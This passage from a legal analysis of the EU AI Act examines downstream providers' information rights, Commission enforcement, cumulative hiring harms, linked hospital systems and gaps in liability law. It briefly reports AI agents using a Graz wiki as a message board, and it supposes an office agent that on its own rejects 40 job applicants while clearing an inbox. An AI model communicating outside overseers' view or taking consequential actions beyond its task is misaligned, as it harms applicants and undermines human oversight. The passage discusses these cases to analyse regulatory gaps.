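As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines in substance. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates for them, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but describes the same threshold of 10^23 operations.

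### Is the information enough to build a lawful hiring tool?

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined the information rules from the downstream company's position. Six of the fifteen authors work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank whose software and compliance teams helped design the work. Their case is a recruitment system that uses another company's model, without further training, to read CVs and job descriptions, score applicants and produce a shortlist for recruiters. They broke down Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which covers technical documentation, into 94 requirements, then wrote 488 questions that developers should be able to answer with evidence.

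For the scoring step alone, the evidence might include:

- tests of whether the model treats otherwise similar applicants from different groups differently (Article 9)
- the assumptions about which parts of a CV predict job performance, with tests that remove those parts and compare the scores (Article 10)
- logs that would reveal, for example, a pattern of rejecting applicants from certain linguistic backgrounds (Article 12)
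- instructions that state which languages and groups the test data covered (Article 13)
- tools that help a recruiter understand why an applicant got a particular score (Article 14)
- a plan for when the model's maker updates it or it stops working (Article 15).

Annex XII supplies little of this. The bank would learn the type and origin of the training data, but not how the maker checked that data for bias, why it made its main design choices or how the model performed in evaluation. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the bank remains legally responsible for a conformity assessment whose evidence it only partly controls. They find that the Code of Practice does not close the gap, because its documentation form largely follows the same two annexes.

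Punzi and colleagues base their argument on a comparison of legal texts and a simplified example. They did not test the questions on a working system or report a case in which a model maker refused to help. The bank could produce much of the evidence itself by giving the model invented CVs and comparing the scores. Punzi and colleagues list benchmark results as evidence available for open models, but anyone with paid access to a closed model can usually benchmark it too. The difference between open and closed models matters more for explanations. A bank can discover that a closed model marks applicants down for career breaks without being able to find out why, and it may then struggle to explain a score usefully to recruiters and rejected applicants.

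The list in Annex XII is a minimum. Article 53 also requires that the information enable downstream providers to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own obligations. A model maker that sent the bank every item in Annex XII could still be in breach if the information was not enough for the bank to comply. Signatories of the Code have also promised to answer further requests for information that downstream providers need for these purposes, normally within 14 days.

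Model makers can answer that Article 53 protects their trade secrets. Competitors would gain a lot from knowing how a company selects its data and designs its training, and some of them are among the thousands of business customers of a popular model. The AI Office receives the same details under a legal duty of confidentiality. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to send the documentation in Annex XI to every customer, but a weaker reason to withhold test results. A model maker can tell a bank that the model gives lower scores to CVs with foreign names without revealing how to build the model.

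The supplier agreements under Article 25, which the 2026 amendment backed with fines, should improve the bank's position from December 2027, though they too allow for trade secrets. Punzi and colleagues discuss these agreements but seem to have used the older text, since one of their questions still cites Article 10(5), which the amendment deleted.

### Enforcement

Providers of new models have owed these duties since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties in the first year and relied on informal talks with companies. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine under Article 101 as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This matches the ceiling for most breaches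 by those in the other roles.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates a general-purpose model. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. This can include as much access as the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it. The Commission can have the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests. It may also appoint outside experts, after checking them for business ties with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

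The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds a breach on first examination. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the breach to act, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A downstream provider can lodge a complaint, and can comment before the Commission closes a case that began with that complaint. The bank can therefore complain if a model maker withholds information.

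The AI Office also supervises some systems, a role that the 2026 amendment widened. It alone is responsible when the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the model it is built on. If OpenAI sold a CV-ranking tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI's compliance for both the tool and the model. If a small firm built the tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise the model. An unrelated employer using either tool would answer to its national authority. Exceptions to the AI Office's sole responsibility include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as certain systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

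The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 recipients, mostly companies that had not yet been in informal contact with the AI Office.

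In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its AI agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission would not say when it received the report. The date matters in judging whether OpenAI reported without undue delay because, according to press reports that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". As of early December, it does not appear to have done so or fined any model provider.

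## Do these duties answer for harms that build up across many actors?

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, about 1 in 1,000 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by all of them (0.5^10). If all ten rely on one model that gives them the same answer about each applicant, 500 in 1,000 will be.

Each employer still rejects half of its applicants, so its records look the same in both cases. The tool may have passed its conformity assessment, and every employer may be following the instructions. This kind of cumulative harm arises from many actors' uses together, though each use alone looks harmless or minor.

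### How often the same person loses everywhere

Real employers agree less than the example assumes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 through pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Its models produced negative recommendations for 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation every time. If each application had independently had a 41.8% chance of a negative recommendation, that share would have been about 0.02%, though this comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others.

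Some of the overlap arose because 42 of the models each served several companies. The researchers also ran applicants' stored game results through every model and found that each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one. But an applicant would have needed to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study covers one vendor and counts "do not recommend" as a rejection, although employers used the advice in different ways.

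Sharing a component has a less certain effect than sharing a whole tool. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably produced more uniform outcomes. Results for systems built on the same general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. Ten vendors that build on one language model may therefore reach different decisions about many of the same applicants.

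Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, listed being locked out of a whole market as a common concern about shared algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) re-examine this concern in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* and point out that the number of jobs does not depend on the software. If ten employers have one post each, ten people get jobs whether or not the employers share an algorithm, and the runner-up at the first firm may be the top candidate at the second. They add that bias may be easier to find when there is only one algorithm to examine.

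This is a good answer to the claim that shared tools put more people out of work, but it leaves open who is left out and why. When employers share one tool that misreads career breaks, it harms the same people every time, whereas ten tools with ten different mistakes would harm different people. A shared flaw is easier to find only if someone examines the results across employers.

### Where the Act reaches such harm, and where it stops

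If all ten employers buy the same tool, its vendor can see results from all of them. Article 72 requires the vendor, as provider, to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance after sale. But this monitoring is meant to check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements, and none of those limits how often the tool may reject the same person. A vendor could therefore monitor diligently without counting repeated rejections.

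Pooled figures can also hide unfairness. Across the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That satisfies the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed a significant breach for Black applicants. An authority would have to look at both individual jobs and the whole market.

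If the ten employers buy ten different tools built on one model, no vendor sees the overlap, and the duty most likely to cover the harm is the model maker's duty to assess systemic risk. The legal definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include effects on fundamental rights and society that spread along the value chain. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that a risk outside the four named in the Code of Practice counts only if it meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk.

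Shared rejection could meet two of those criteria, since it can spread at scale and, with enough employers, have a significant impact. It would probably fail the third, which requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, because smaller, older models can rank CVs too. The third criterion would also exclude many slow social harms, such as a gradual narrowing of the news and advice people receive. Much of that harm would come from private or low-risk uses, for which the Act requires little or nothing.

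Incident reports could in principle let authorities compare firms, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that providers must report a serious incident only where they can establish a causal link to their system or model. Lawful job rejections are not serious incidents, even when they come from ten different employers.

*Beyond the Individual* (2021), by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, distinguishes harm to individuals and groups from harm to interests that society as a whole shares, such as democracy, equality and the rule of law. Legal remedies usually depend on a person who can show an injury, but societal harm may leave each person with a loss too small or too hard to prove, even when the total is large.

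### Four linked systems in a hospital

In the hiring example, many organisations use the same technology. Schnurr gives a case in which one organisation uses several technologies together. A hospital runs four high-risk systems from four vendors, each with its own conformity assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
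- System C monitors patients on the ward. Its alarm is more sensitive for those whom A rates as high-risk and less sensitive for the rest, to spare nurses false alarms.
- System D helps allocate beds and decide on discharges, partly from C's predictions.

A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned for this in its first assessment, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C tested their systems on A's old ratings.

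Suppose A now rates a 78-year-old woman as low-risk, when the old version would have rated her as high-risk. The new rating may be more accurate, but it also lowers the sensitivity of C's alarm for her to a level that C's vendor chose for patients the old version of A rated as low-risk. If she deteriorates, C will warn the nurses later than it would have before, and D may already have recommended sending her home.

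Several duties are relevant to harms that build up across many actors. Article 15 requires C to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with other systems. Article 72 requires the vendors to monitor interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Article 26 makes the hospital responsible for the relevance of the input data it controls, which may include the ratings it sends from A to C.

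However, the companies need information to act on these duties, and the Act does not clearly require anyone to send it. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of changes. A's vendor may not know that C uses A's ratings, and C's vendor may not know that A has changed. The hospital knows about the connection but may not understand how a recalibration affects it. Supplier agreements under Article 25 may not help either, because the hospital, rather than C's vendor, connected the two systems.

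Each company can see only a short way along the chain, up to what Cobbe, Veale and Singh call its "accountability horizon" in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). Reed, Austria and colleagues build on their work in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) and give three reasons why the final user may not know of a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know of it, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact. The hospital's problem is of the third kind, so it might not come to light even if each vendor fully disclosed what it knew about its own product.

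If the patient died, investigators would probably start with C, which sounded the alarm too late. They would find that nobody had altered it and that it had performed as it did in its vendor's tests.

### AI agents and purposes that nobody chose

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, create a further gap. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to clear an inbox. The agent finds 60 job applications, judges 40 of them weak and sends refusals. Evaluating job applicants is a high-risk use, but the provider did not sell the agent for hiring, and the employer did not decide to use it that way.

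Schnurr considers Article 25's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. If the employer has not changed the system's purpose, it does not even have to tell the 40 applicants that an AI assessed them.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would put more of the responsibility on the agent's provider. Under the guidelines, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A provider that does so would still avoid that classification, even though its agent might send the refusals anyway.

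Agents could also cause the harm in the ten-employer example without a shared hiring tool. Reed and colleagues warn that agents at different firms, trained on overlapping data and similar models, may arrive at the same strategies without the firms agreeing to do so. They are mainly concerned about financial markets, where many agents selling at once could make prices fall suddenly. Agents that sort job applications could converge in the same way, though Reed and colleagues offer no evidence that this has happened.

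### Do other laws fill the gap?

Defenders of the Act can reply that other laws also apply. Data-protection law deals well with the office agent. Reed and colleagues argue that an organisation that chooses to use an agent on personal data is responsible for what the agent does with it. They cite the Dutch tax authority, whose scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch data-protection regulator rejected the authority's argument that no human had decided to discriminate. But a single body caused all the harm in that case, whereas the hiring example has ten employers with separate responsibilities.

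Discrimination law protects people whom employers reject because of characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin, but it does not generally help someone whom every hiring tool scores low because of an unusual CV layout. Platform law requires very large online platforms to assess systemic risks from their services, including their recommender systems. It does not cover hiring tools or hospital wards.

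Liability law is the most important of these layers, because the AI Act itself gives victims no compensation. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, expects two directives to close the gap. One was the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume that a company's breach of an AI Act rule caused the harm that rule was meant to prevent. Teichmann treats it as pending, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Even if adopted, it would not have helped in the pure ten-employer case, where nobody breaches anything.

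The other is the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. Its preamble states that discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves lead to liability, so a rejected applicant cannot use it to claim lost wages.

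The hospital patient has a much better case, because the directive covers physical injury. If the vendors of A and C are both liable, she can recover the full amount from either, and they can divide the liability between themselves. She must still show that at least one product was defective, which is hard when A has become more accurate and C has not changed. The directive helps by requiring courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the one in question. As Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI*, courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after sale. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A claim against the hospital itself would rest on national law.

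Outside the EU, a job applicant whose harm builds up across many employers may be able to sue the one vendor they all use. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which an American federal court in 2024 let a claim proceed on the theory that a screening vendor had acted as the employers' agent.

Another reply is that wider duties would burden suppliers that cannot foresee how customers will use their products. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that rules for general-purpose models tend to rest on technical features such as computing power, because the models' many uses share little else. Those features are often poor guides to harm. This is a strong argument against making a model maker answer for every hiring decision made with its model, but a much weaker one against requiring a company to announce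 a change or analyse results it already holds.

### What the proposed remedies would catch

Teichmann would allocate duties by four principles: who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits from the AI and who can act. If ten employers share one hiring tool, most of these principles would place the duties on the vendor, which built the tool, profits from every sale and can compare the results.

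When ten tools are built on one model, the principles point to different companies. The model maker controls the shared component, but each vendor knows only its own customers. In the hospital, A's vendor controls the update, the hospital controls the connection, and C's vendor knows which inputs its alarm can handle. Teichmann expects the principles to stop companies from blaming each other, but here each could do so with some justification. The principles help divide responsibility for a problem only after someone has discovered it.

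Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. Such reviews would catch a hiring tool that regular retraining had gradually made less accurate for one group. They would miss the problem with the ten employers, whose tool need not change. They would probably miss the hospital's problem too, since a review of A would show an improvement and a review of C would show no updates. To catch that problem, a review would have to treat the four systems as a unit. Wang and colleagues propose something similar in principle, which is to regulate the whole "risk chain" for a particular use.

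A warning before the update might be enough for the hospital. Schnurr asks the AI Office to clarify when companies must notify each other of changes, and Teichmann proposes standard contract terms requiring model makers to tell customers about newly discovered risks. Similar terms for A's vendor would require it to warn the hospital, which would then ask the vendors of B and C to retest their systems with the new ratings. Notices would do little for the ten employers, because nothing has happened that anyone would report.

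In that case, someone has to compare results across firms. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that companies already collect under the Act in the AI Office or another central body. An authority could also send the same invented CVs through many hiring tools and count how many every tool rejects, which would avoid tracking real applicants. Cloud and model platforms could identify which tools share a model and warn all affected customers before changing it.

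Britain already has a way to regulate such platforms in finance. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, describe how the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Those suppliers must assess themselves every year and rehearse disruptions. A similar regime for hospitals would help if a cloud service went down, but it would not catch A's recalibration or a hiring model that runs without interruption and keeps rejecting the same people.

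Drawing on environmental law, Smuha proposes public monitoring of AI's effects on society, as well as rights to information and access to the courts that do not require proof of individual harm. An association of jobseekers could then challenge a pattern of rejections across employers even if none of its members could show which job they had missed out on.

According to Hedden and Raghavan, the philosopher Kathleen Creel favours having individual firms introduce some randomness into screening. Suppose each of the ten employers gave a recruiter a random tenth of the applications that the shared model had rejected. Someone the model always rejects would then have a 65% chance of having at least one recruiter read their application. The share of people whose applications no recruiter reads would fall from 50% to about 17%. Employers could do this without sharing any data, though it would take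 up some of their recruiters' time. Randomness would not help in the hospital, where the alarm has to depend on the patient's condition.
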